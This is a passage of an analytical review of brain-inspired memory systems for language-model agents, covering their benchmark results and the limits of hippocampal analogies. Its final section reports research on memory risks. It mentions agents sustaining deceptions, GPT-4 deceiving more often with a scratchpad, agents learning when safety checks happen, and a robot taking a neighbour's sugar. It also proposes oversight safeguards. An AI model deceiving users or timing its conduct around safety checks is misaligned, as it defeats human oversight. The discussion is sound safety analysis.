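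If every list has a weight of 1, a record that comes first in the word search and third on the timeline scores 1/61 + 1/63, or about 0.032. A record that comes first in one list and is missing from the others scores about 0.016.

BMAM answered 78.45% of the LoCoMo questions correctly. The strongest rival, MemOS, scored 73.90% when the researchers ran it with the same language model, but that run left out the unanswerable questions. On the answerable questions alone, BMAM's score works out at about 76% or 77%, a lead of two or three points. On LongMemEval, BMAM scored 67.6%, well behind MemOS at 77.8%.

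The researchers removed components one or two at a time and repeated the test on one conversation with 199 questions:

| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.4% |
| Hippocampus | 52.8% |
| Amygdala | 75.4% |
| Basal ganglia | 76.9% |
| Temporal lobe | 81.4% |
| Prefrontal cortex | 82.4% |
| Hippocampus and temporal lobe | 74.4% |
| Hippocampus and amygdala | 73.4% |

When components were removed one at a time, only removing the hippocampus made a statistically significant difference. This component holds the record of the conversation, so the result shows that an agent needs its records, as it would in any design. Even that result is doubtful, because removing the hippocampus together with another component did far less harm than removing it alone. Li and colleagues interpret the results of removing components in pairs as evidence that the components work together, but the figures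 don't support that.

The timeline had mixed results too. In a sample of 50 wrong answers, 38% involved confusion about time. After the researchers narrowed the rules that trigger reasoning about dates, accuracy on the 13 questions about time in one LoCoMo conversation rose from 76.9% to 84.6%, a gain of one correct answer. On LongMemEval, the same change lowered accuracy on questions about time from 59.4% to 54.9%.

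### Recall in several steps

A person trying to remember an event often uses one recovered detail to find the next. Ji, Li and Hooi (2026), in *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved*, built this into a system called MRAgent. A language model turns conversations into a graph with three levels. Cues are keywords such as a person's name, tags are short phrases that describe how a cue relates to a memory, and the content is the memory itself. The model looks at a cue's tags first and reads only the memories linked to the promising ones. Each memory it reads can supply new cues.

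MRAgent took five turns to answer the LoCoMo question "Which of Joanna's screenplays were rejected by production companies?" It found the submissions and rejections, read the surrounding conversation, looked up facts about each screenplay, and compared dates. It correctly concluded that her first and third screenplays had been rejected.

The researchers call this reconstruction, but it isn't generative recall, because MRAgent only chooses which stored records to read next.

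They also proved that choosing each lookup after reading the last one is more powerful than choosing them all in advance. In the proof, the memory is a branching tree, and each note on the right path reveals which of two notes to open next. With six lookups, a system that reads as it goes can follow five branches and always find the answer, while a system that picks all six notes beforehand has at most a 6 in 32 chance of including the one with the answer. The proof applies to any repeated search, including IRCoT, which has no connection with the hippocampus.

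With Gemini 2.5 Flash as its language model, MRAgent scored 84.2% on LoCoMo, compared with 68.3% for the best rival and 61.3% for ordinary RAG. In tests on questions that need several facts, most of the gain came from repeated search. Versions that searched over several turns beat those that searched once, whatever the graph's structure. Adding turns kept improving results, while adding searches within a turn soon stopped helping. Tags also helped when the system searched only once.

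The rival systems retrieved in a fixed way, whereas MRAgent could take eight turns with ten searches in each. The experiment didn't include a version that could search an ordinary vector store as many times, so it's hard to say how much the cues and tags contribute to the final score.

### Following one question through RippleMem

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RippleMem*, also let one memory lead to another, but along links that the system creates in advance. A language model rewrites each event as a sentence that makes sense on its own and records the people, places and times involved. The system links two events if their sentences have very similar embeddings, or if their details overlap enough. It measures that overlap with

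$$s = \frac{0.5\,u_P + 0.2\,u_L + 0.3\,u_T}{\text{total weight of the details that both events have}}$$

Here $u_P$ is the number of people mentioned in both events divided by the number mentioned in at least one, and $u_L$ is the same ratio for places. $u_T$ is 1 if the events overlap in time and $e^{-g/7}$ otherwise, where $g$ is the gap in days.

One example is the question about John's books. On 29 April, John recommended *The Name of the Wind*. On 16 June, James asked John for more suggestions, and John named three series. None of these events has a recorded place, so the total weight is 0.8.

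| Pair of events | $u_P$ | $u_T$ | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| James's request and John's reply, both 16 June | 0.5 | 1 | 0.69 |
| April recommendation and James's request | 1 | 0.001 | 0.63 |
| April recommendation and John's reply | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.31 |

The threshold for a link is 0.60, so James's request is close enough to John's reply, but the April recommendation isn't.

The system first searches by meaning, by words, and by the recorded details. This finds the April recommendation, James's request, and a later message in which he thanks John, but not the names of the three series. A language model then judges these results incomplete, chooses the request and the thanks as starting points, and describes the missing information as other books that John recommended to James. The system follows links from the starting points for up to two steps and compares what it finds with the description.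 It recovers two memories that name the three series, and the final answer includes all four items on the reference list.

This is a practical form of pattern completion, but the links are crude. Any two events without a place score at least 0.625 if they involve the same people, however far apart they are. A conversation between two people contains many such pairs. A limit of six such links per event keeps the graph manageable.

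RippleMem scored 87.14% on the 1,540 LoCoMo questions that have answers. The researchers then removed its parts in turn:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 87.14% |
| No language model to plan the second search | 84.35% |
| No links based on people, places and times | 83.83% |
| No following of links | 83.12% |

Following links in RippleMem adds about four points to a search that already finds most of the answers. RF-Mem, a rival method of recollection, scored 83.83% when the researchers gave it the same event records. RippleMem scored 86.62% when a language model chose its links, but building its memory then took about 28 times as many tokens.

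### A network that stores events in order

In ARTEM, the system that Tan and colleagues tested on the four episodic tasks, a language model extracts each event's time, place, participants and meaning, and a separate neural network called STEM (Spatial-Temporal Episodic Memory) stores them. STEM draws on adaptive resonance theory, an account of how a brain could keep learning without overwriting what it knows. Such a network compares each input with its existing categories, refines one that matches closely enough, and creates a new one if none does. Learning about a new event should therefore do little damage to memories of unrelated old events.

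EM-ART, an earlier network in this tradition, records the order of events in their activity levels. *A Stabilized Feedback Episodic Memory (SF-EM) and Home Service Provision Framework* (2019) explains that the activity of each earlier event shrinks by a fixed factor whenever a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.5, buying a ticket, finding the seat and hearing the man shout would leave activities of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Sorting these numbers recovers the order, and another layer stores the whole pattern as one episode. A single number can't record an event that happens twice, so a later design, Deep ART, adds channels that distinguish repeated events. EM-ART also gives each memory a strength that fades unless reinforced, and deletes the memory when its strength falls below a threshold.

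Tan and colleagues report that, with several popular language models, ARTEM did better than RAG, fine-tuning, or putting the material in the context window. These comparisons don't separate STEM's contribution from that of the language model, which gives each event a time and place that ordinary RAG may lack. A useful control would store the same events in an ordinary database and sort them by date.

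### The module called Hippocampus

*HIPPOCAMPUS* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) takes its name from neuroscience, but its design comes from data compression. The system gives every token a fixed random list of numbers, mostly zeros, and adds up the lists of neighbouring tokens so that the result reflects the context. It then reduces this sum to a short string of ones and zeros, called a signature. To answer a question, a language model picks out keywords, and the system converts them to signatures and looks for stored signatures that differ in only a few bits, which a processor can count extremely fast. Each match points to a position in a compressed copy of the conversation, from which the system recovers the exact words.

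Separating a small index from the stored content loosely resembles hippocampal indexing, but any database index does the same. The search does not complete patterns or separate similar events. The module is useful for its speed. It took about 1.1 seconds and read about 1,300 tokens per LoCoMo question, while MemGPT, an older memory system, took about 34 seconds and read about 16,900 tokens.

### The language model, the text and the marking

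BMAM, MRAgent and RippleMem all report results on the two common benchmarks, but under different conditions:

| System | Language model | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMAM | GPT-4o-mini | 78.5% | 67.6% |
| MRAgent | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.2% | 73.0% |
| MRAgent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.3% | 86.8% |
| RippleMem | GPT-4.1-mini | 87.1% | 84.8% or 86.6%, depending on the judge and embedding model |

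MRAgent's LongMemEval figures cover only four of the benchmark's six question types. In its last LongMemEval run, Claude searched memories that Gemini had built, and changing only the search model raised the score by nearly 14 points. On LoCoMo, switching from Gemini to Claude raised the score of LangMem, a rival system, from 62.9% to 78.6% but made almost no difference to ordinary RAG, so the ranking of memory systems depends partly on the model that runs them.

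Scores for the same system also vary widely between papers. Zep, which keeps a graph of dated facts, scores 59.2% on LoCoMo in *BMAM* and 76.7% in *RippleMem*. MemOS scores 77.8% on LongMemEval in *BMAM*, but about 24% when calculated from the results in *HIPPOCAMPUS*. The papers may also classify questions differently. *BMAM* counts 70 open-domain questions in a single LoCoMo conversation, while the scores in *RippleMem* imply only 96 across all ten conversations. Comparisons are informative only when one group has run all the systems in the same way.

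The RippleMem experiments come closest to this, and they include two simple alternatives. The first puts the whole LoCoMo conversation in GPT-4.1-mini's context window, and the model answered 69.7% of the questions. That is far below RippleMem's score but better than three memory systems in the same table, including Mem0 at 62.3%. The second, MemPalace, searches for whole sessions and gives them to the model. It scored 81.75% with five sessions. With ten, it scored 86.69%, practically the same as RippleMem.

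MemPalace needed about 7,500 tokens of text per question to do this, compared with 1,470 for RippleMem. But RippleMem's language model uses another 2,880 tokens, on average, to plan the second search, which reduces the saving from about four-fifths to less than half. Microsoft's sleep-inspired system had no advantage over ordinary search on long conversations either.

A good memory can help more on a harder test such as EverMemBench, which has 2,400 questions about five projects, each with many people talking in several groups. RippleMem scored 54.75%, RF-Mem 52.42%, and a model given the whole history in context 37.58%. That model answered 84% of the questions that needed a single fact, but under 2% of those that needed several. RippleMem answered only 22% of the questions that needed several facts, so linking scattered facts is far from solved. All these experiments used models from 2024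 and 2025, and newer ones may make better use of a long context.

### Facts that go out of date

Keeping a complete record can hurt an agent's performance when facts change. A user might say she is vegetarian, report months later that she now eats fish, and eventually go back to being vegetarian. A search for her diet finds all three statements, and their wording may not show which is current. In one 2026 experiment, after facts had changed, an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31.

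Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Caching for the Future*, borrowed a possible remedy from scrub jays. Jays that have hidden both worms and peanuts go back for the worms after a short delay, but for the peanuts after a long one, when the worms will have rotted. The researchers' system, ScrubJay-MEM, similarly estimates how quickly each memory will spoil. The usefulness of a memory after time $t$ is

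$$U = V e^{-\pi t/\tau}$$

where $V$ is its initial value, $\pi$ is its perishability and $\tau$ is the period for which it is likely to be useful. Suppose two memories have the same $V$ and a $\tau$ of 10 days. After 20 days, a passing detail with a perishability of 0.9 keeps 17% of its value, while a stable fact with a perishability of 0.05 keeps 90%.

On questions about the order of events in long stories, ScrubJay-MEM scored 61.6 with a small language model, ahead of 57.7 for Contriever, an ordinary embedding search. With a larger model, Contriever led 78.7 to 72.8. On a task that requires comparing old facts with new ones, ScrubJay-MEM's decay hurt performance because it hid the old facts.

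The researchers also built a test with 1,320 questions at five delays. A system has to recall a fact and judge whether it still holds, for example when someone asks weeks later about the room for a morning meeting. ScrubJay-MEM scored 37.1% and a plain embedding search scored 37.0%, with both returning only the best-matching memory. A system that passed the retrieved memories and their ages to a language model scored 67.2%.

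Bhandari and colleagues put more weight on a measure of how well a system copes with a delay it was not calibrated for:

$$\text{gap} = A_2 + A_4 - 2A_3$$

Here $A_3$ is the accuracy at the new delay, and $A_2$ and $A_4$ are the accuracies at the delays on either side. The paper counts a positive gap as success and reports 0.108 for ScrubJay-MEM. But as printed, the formula gives a positive gap when a system does worse at the new delay than its neighbouring scores predict. For example, if accuracy were 40% at both neighbouring delays, a gap of 0.108 would mean 34.6% at the new one.

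Decay is a poor substitute for recording that a fact has changed. The user's first statement about her diet is older than the one about fish but closer to the truth now. Zep handles such changes more directly, recording when each fact holds and marking facts that new information has replaced. The HP Labs store similarly records when objects enter and leave working memory. An agent with such records can answer questions about both the user's current diet and her diet last spring.

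## Where does the step from brain to neural network fail?

ScrubJay-MEM borrowed its decay rule from scrub jays, whose stored worms rot at a fairly predictable rate. The researchers described the jays correctly, but the agent had to remember people's diets, which don't change on any such schedule.

Every idea that designers take from the medial temporal lobe (MTL) depends on the same kind of inference, which has three premises:

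1. The brain has a certain feature.
2. That feature produces an ability the designer wants.
3. The conditions that make the feature useful in the brain also hold for the machine.

A design can work even if one of these is false, because engineers sometimes build useful things from mistaken theories. But then evidence about the brain is no reason to expect the design to work, and any such reason has to come from testing the machine.

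### Features the brain may not have

The HP Labs design follows a division between the AT and PM networks that researchers have since revised, and they still disagree about whether the human hippocampus separates similar events. Most designs can still work if the neuroscience changes. For example, storing a mug and its place in separate codes is convenient wherever the brain draws the boundary. Murphy and colleagues also suggest that their store could support a kind of imagination by sampling stored objects and relations and adding some noise. They cite the amnesic patients who described imagined scenes poorly, but the sampling would work whatever the hippocampus contributes to imagination.

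More often, the machine's version of a feature differs from the brain's. *Elements of episodic memory* (Boyle and Blomkvist, 2024) reviews agents inspired by episodic memory. One network stores a compressed picture and fills in the missing parts by continuing a sequence of numbers from left to right, whereas people probably combine what they remember with what they expect. Prioritised Replay favours steps with surprising rewards, but human memory also seems to favour events that caused joy, sadness or anger. Boyle and Blomkvist therefore prefer to call these agents' memory "event memory". They point out that animal researchers call a jay's memory "episodic-like", so calling an agent's memory "episodic" makes it sound more human than the jay's.

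*Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory in language models, treats the psychological terms as a vocabulary for designers. The terms help an engineer classify a stored item as an event, a fact, a temporary task state or a reusable procedure, but they are not evidence that the machine remembers as people do.

### Features that may not produce the ability

MemPalace, the simple system that nearly matched RippleMem when it retrieved ten sessions, takes its structure from the memory palace, an ancient technique of imagining items placed along a route through a building. The technique works for people. In one study, they recalled about 26 words from a list before six weeks of training and about 62 after.

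Dey and Viradecha (2026), in *Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory*, examined the system's code and found that its "wings" and "rooms" are labels on passages in an ordinary vector database. On LongMemEval, a plain search of the exact text placed a correct session among the first five results for 96.6% of questions. The figure was 89.4% when the search used the room labels and 84.2% when it used compressed summaries. A memory palace helps people because it engages brain regions that handle navigation. The database compares lists of numbers, and calling a label a "room" doesn't change the comparison. The labels may still help users organise their material.

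Boyle and Blomkvist find that researchers too rarely retest an agent with its memory removed. They usually compare whole systems, which differ in other ways too. DQN, for example, limits every reward to between −1 and 1, while Neural Episodic Control records the true value, which is a key reason it finds strategies that DQN misses. HippoRAG has not been compared in this way with a graph retriever that is not modelled on the hippocampus.

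Removing a feature can also show that an ability doesn't depend on it. Many psychologists believe that episodic memory helps people plan by letting them imagine the future. One agent that Boyle and Blomkvist discuss, Temporal Value Transport, had to pick up a key, spend time on an unrelated task, open a door with the key to see a coloured square, and later press a button of the same colour. It solved this by storing events and revaluing earlier actions once a later reward arrived. Given its design, the agent probably didn't simulate the future at all. This doesn't show how people plan, but designers who want an agent to plan need not start by giving it the ability to imagine the future.

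### Searching the whole store at once

Murphy and colleagues justified their search trees by pointing to a difference in hardware. They suggest that a brain might be able to search its entire memory because all its elements can work in parallel, while a computer would need too much energy, computation or time.

In Rolls's account of CA3, all memories share one set of connections. This lets a cue act on all of them at once, but it limits how many the network can hold. A computer can store millions of records without interference between them, but each record it checks takes time.

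If the kitchen robot kept a vector of 1,000 numbers for each of its 700,000 changes a year, at four bytes a number, a year's vectors would take up 2.8 gigabytes. A graphics processor in a data centre, reading about 3 terabytes a second, could search them all in about a millisecond. A small computer inside the robot, reading 100 gigabytes a second, would need 28 milliseconds, which is most of the time between two camera frames. That is fast enough to answer a person's question but too slow to search on every frame, and after ten years each search would take more than a quarter of a second. An approximate vector index, such as the one in MemPalace's database, is faster because it checks only a small share of the vectors, but it sometimes misses the best match.

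A computer can therefore scan a store of this size instead of searching it with trees. The program can ignore colour by leaving that number out of the comparison. The scan also tolerates small errors in a vector that would lead a tree search to the wrong leaf. The design still needs features that keep colour separate from size, but now only to handle vague queries.

For a language-model agent, the expensive step comes after the search, when the model reads what the search has found. Peng (2026), in *MemoryTax*, measured this on one LoCoMo conversation of 419 turns, with 152 questions and Claude Opus 5.5 as the model:

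| What the model reads for each question | Cost per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| The whole conversation | 11.7 cents | 95% |
| Eight turns found by keyword search, with their neighbours | 1.3 cents | 90% |
| Whatever Pi, a coding agent, finds in the file with its own tools | 4.6 cents | 99% |

Pi's lead in accuracy came mostly from photo captions that only the coding agents could read. On the 88 questions that didn't involve photos, it got one more answer right than the model that was given the whole conversation. Peng ran each method once, so small differences in accuracy mean little, but a ninefold difference in price is unlikely to disappear in a second run. The price difference also grows as the history gets longer if the model has to read everything each time.

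### Forgetting when storage is cheap

The hippocampus may have to overwrite old memories because its capacity is limited. A machine has much less reason to do so. Exchanging 10,000 words a day with an agent would produce about 22 megabytes of text in a year. Even a robot's camera, recording eight hours a day at a modest one megabit a second, would fill only about 1.3 terabytes in a year, although the storage cost would be noticeable for a company with thousands of robots. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), a survey, notes that many systems avoid deleting memories when storage cost isn't critical.

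Forgetting does more than save space. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) lists filtering out noise and reducing interference between conflicting memories among the purposes of forgetting. A larger store also takes more computation to search and contains more wrong answers that resemble the right one. HippoRAG's rivals had trouble with such answers when several facts shared a cue.

Kerestecioglu and colleagues provide a partial test. They gave LongMemEval's 500 questions to their system twice, first with a history of about 50 sessions for each question and then with 475. An ordinary search that kept everything fell from 78.4% to 71.2% as the history grew, so the extra material probably did interfere. They then pruned the longer history to various sizes:

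| Limit on the store | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, with ordinary search | 71.2% |
| 200,000 tokens | 70.1% |
| 115,000 tokens | 65.6% |
| 50,000 tokens | 49.2% |
| 25,000 tokens | 38.8% |

Pruning did not recover any of the lost accuracy, even though the pruned versions gave the model 35 passages to read instead of 10. Heavier pruning removed the passages that held the answers. Kerestecioglu and colleagues fairly object that these conversations contain little repetition for their system to remove. Their method did well on the repetitive log of a software project, but the best rate of decay was so slow that they concluded working agents need longer memories than human biology would suggest.

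Interference therefore justifies removing duplicates and ranking old material lower, but not deleting old records. A computer can move a record to an archive, where it stays available without interfering with ordinary searches. A network that stores all its memories in the same connections, as CA3 does in Rolls's theory, can't do this, because an old memory takes up capacity even when it isn't needed.

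The benefit of replaying in sequence also depends on the machine's resources. In a study that Boyle and Blomkvist describe, an agent learned to navigate better when it replayed its experiences in sequence, as rats do, than when it replayed them at random, but only if the number of replays was limited. The researchers suggested that limited computing resources might explain why the brain replays in sequence. If so, an engineer who can run many replays would have less reason to copy the order.

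### Is a hippocampus necessary for general intelligence?

Park (2026), in *Position*, argues that language models can't reach human-level general intelligence without a memory modelled on the hippocampus. The argument relies on the distinction between explicit memory, which covers facts and events, and implicit memory, which covers skills and habits. Park compares a language model's learning to implicit memory because training makes small changes across many weights, driven by prediction errors. In people, planning, logical reasoning and awareness of what one knows depend heavily on explicit memory, so Park concludes that a model needs explicit memory to acquire these abilities fully.

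To show that the link is causal, Park cites patients such as H.M. and experiments in which researchers switched hippocampal cells on and off. This is good evidence that human brains need the hippocampus to form new memories of events. It is weaker evidence about reasoning, since H.M.'s IQ did not fall after his operation. He kept his old general knowledge, which Park also counts as explicit memory. But if that knowledge kept his reasoning intact, then reasoning depends on knowledge that the cortex can hold without the hippocampus. Lesions in human brains also can't show that a different kind of system, such as a neural network, needs a hippocampus.

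Park replies that the computation matters, not the material that carries it out. When researchers copied the wiring of a worm's nervous system into a robot, the robot behaved much like the worm. But this supports the claim that a copy of the hippocampus would be sufficient, while Park needs to show that one is necessary.

The examples in the paper are also hard to interpret. ChatGPT-5 added a row of 108 ones and got 120, and it couldn't reliably swap the letters "a" and "e" as it wrote. Language models have since improved greatly, especially in mathematics. Park anticipates this and says that success on such problems wouldn't be evidence of explicit memory, because companies can train on the reported failures. By this reasoning, later successes don't count against the theory, even though the failures support it. Park does propose a fairer test, which is to train a model without any multiplication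 problems, teach it addition and the definition of multiplication, and see whether it can multiply large numbers.

Park's account of why explicit memory evolved is more useful to a designer. An animal can't learn that a fruit is poisonous by eating it hundreds of times, so it has to learn from one experience. A computer program can easily play millions of games or check a mathematical proof automatically, so it can do without explicit memory in such tasks. But a household robot can't break hundreds of mugs to learn which shelf is loose, so fast learning is useful to some machines for the same reason it is useful to animals. The results for episodic control agree with this. In a three-dimensional maze where rewards were very rare, Blundell's agent learned from the few it found, while none of the systems it was compared with learned a useful strategy.

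Park also argues that RAG can't fill the gap, partly because it must decide immediately whether each piece of information is worth keeping. This is true of systems that extract facts as they go, but not of a store that keeps every word, which is closer to what Park wants from a hippocampus. The objection is stronger for continuous video and sound, which a robot can't turn into text fast enough to act on.

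### Borrowing the experiments

Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, propose instead transferring "experimental logic, not anatomical parts" between the two fields. They say that nobody should call a component an artificial hippocampus just because it helps with retrieval. Researchers can change a language model's weights, temporary activity, context or external memory separately, then rerun the same test. They can rarely do anything so precise to a human brain. Salehjahromi and colleagues therefore suggest running experiments on models first, then testing the resulting ideas in animals and then people.

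They add that a result in a language model is only a hypothesis about the brain, and they expect some of these hypotheses to fail because body, emotion and development shape biological memory. The same caution should apply in the opposite direction. A finding about the hippocampus suggests a mechanism to try in an agent, and removing that mechanism from the agent shows whether it works.

People who edit facts in a language model check that the change holds when they reword the question, that it leaves unrelated knowledge alone, and that it lasts. Most comparisons of agent memory leave out these tests, but an engineer could apply them. After the user says that she now eats fish, the agent should answer correctly whether someone asks about her diet or about a restaurant. It should still know about her nut allergy, and it should remember both in the next session.

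Boyle and Blomkvist take a middle position. They think agents could eventually serve as models of human memory, because researchers can cleanly remove one process from an agent without the ethical problems of damaging an animal's brain. But that would require testing agents on the same memory tasks as people, which few studies do. For now, they see agents as sources of ideas about how episodic memory might work.

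### An exact record or a reconstruction?

People make mistakes as they reconstruct their memories, and some researchers want robots to reconstruct theirs too. *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society* describes recall as running an internal simulation from a few stored parameters, so that a robot can adapt an old episode to its present circumstances. The article acknowledges that this can produce errors, as it does in eyewitnesses under stress.

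Inaccurate memory can even be an advantage. One agent that Boyle and Blomkvist describe stored an experience only when its predictions were far enough off. Its memory therefore held surprising events close together, with little of the uneventful time between them. This led the agent to expect rewards more often than it would find them, so it explored more and, when rewards were scarce, collected more than agents with accurate memories. However, such an agent would give a poor answer if its owner asked how long it had spent looking. Because distortions that improve action can make a record less accurate, agents need separate memory stores for the two purposes.

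People who need an accurate account don't rely on their own recall either. They keep minutes, diaries and photographs. A computer can keep such a record automatically, and it has a further reason to do so, because its owner can replace the model that reads it. Peng had different models write memories of the LoCoMo conversation and then had other models answer from them:

| Model that wrote the memory | Zep, read by GPT-4o-mini | Zep, read by Claude Opus 5.5 | Mem0, read by GPT-4o-mini | Mem0, read by Claude Opus 5.5 |
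|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43% | 45% | 78% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66% | 87% | 89% | 95% |

A stronger model gained little from reading a memory that a weaker model had written, because it couldn't recover what the weaker model had left out. Given the full conversation, the stronger model answered 95% of the questions correctly. Building Mem0's memory with Claude Opus 5.5 cost $25.88, more than the $17.84 it cost to answer all the questions by rereading the whole conversation each time. Mem0 would have become cheaper only after 596 questions. These results come from one conversation that fits easily in a context window, so designed memories may do better on longer histories.

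There is some evidence that agents benefit from an active memory. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* reports that replacing one with a long context window cut the completion of linked tasks over several sessions from over 80% to about 45%. But that experiment compared organised memory with reading everything, not with searching the exact record, as an agent like Pi can. Such an agent could also write summaries, which would give it the flexibility of reconstruction, and check them against the record.

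### Who controls the record

In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, the computer scientist Chad DeChant gives other reasons to keep machine memory unlike ours. An agent that remembers its actions is easier to monitor and can help explain why it did something. People can also withhold an agent's memories of its own past more easily than any other information, since the agent can find almost anything else on the internet.

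The same memory creates risks. An agent has to remember what it has done and what it has told people to keep up a long deception. In one simulation, GPT-4 deceived people about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning, although a scratchpad is a very crude memory of events. An agent might also learn when safety checks usually happen, or remember things that a family, a company or a government could use to spy on someone. It could also draw the wrong lesson from an episode. DeChant imagines a household robot that sees its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour and later walks into the neighbour's flat to take some, because it didn't understand that the owner had asked first.

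DeChant proposes four safeguards:

- People should be able to interpret the memories, by reading them directly or by asking questions about them.
- Users should be able to add and delete memories.
- Engineers should be able to separate the memories from the rest of the system.
- The agent itself should not be able to edit them.

Human memory meets none of these conditions fully. The brain stores each event across many regions, and each recall may change the memory. Kerestecioglu and colleagues copied this effect by letting their system change a memory after retrieving it. A system that followed DeChant's proposal would instead add the new information as a separate, dated entry and leave the old one unchanged. The agent would also have to have no control over the recording, which is difficult to ensure if it has general access to the computer's files.

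The safeguards can also conflict with the purposes DeChant gives for memory. Someone who used an agent to commit a crime could delete the evidence, so the power to delete must be limited if the record is also meant for oversight. But privacy is a good reason to forget, regardless of storage limits. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) argues for explicit rules about what an agent keeps, and points out that most neural memory stores provide no way to trace where an item came from.

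An agent that has summarised an event, or trained its weights on it during a "sleep" phase, keeps traces of the event after the user deletes the original. Engineers can delete a summary if it lists the records it came from. Removing information from a model's weights is harder. DeChant notes that methods for doing so are still unreliable, and Salehjahromi and colleagues found no system, biological or artificial, in which researchers could remove one association without changing related knowledge. If engineers train the weights on a user's episodes, as consolidation theory would suggest, they may not be able to honour a request to forget.
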